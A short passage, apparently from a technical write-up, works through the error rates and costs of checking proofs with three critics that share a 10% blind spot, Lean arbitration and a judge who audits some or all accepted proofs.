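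Suppose three critics share the 10% blind spot from the earlier table and Lean settles every dispute correctly. The critics let through about 10.1% of flawed proofs. If a judge also reads a random tenth of the accepted proofs in full, the share that gets through falls only to 9.1%, but the developers find out what the critics are missing. This takes an average of 6.4 rulings per accepted proof. If the judge reads every accepted proof in full, about 0.3% of flawed proofs get through. That takes 64 rulings per proof and brings back the false alarms, so it makes most sense for proofs that many later results will use.
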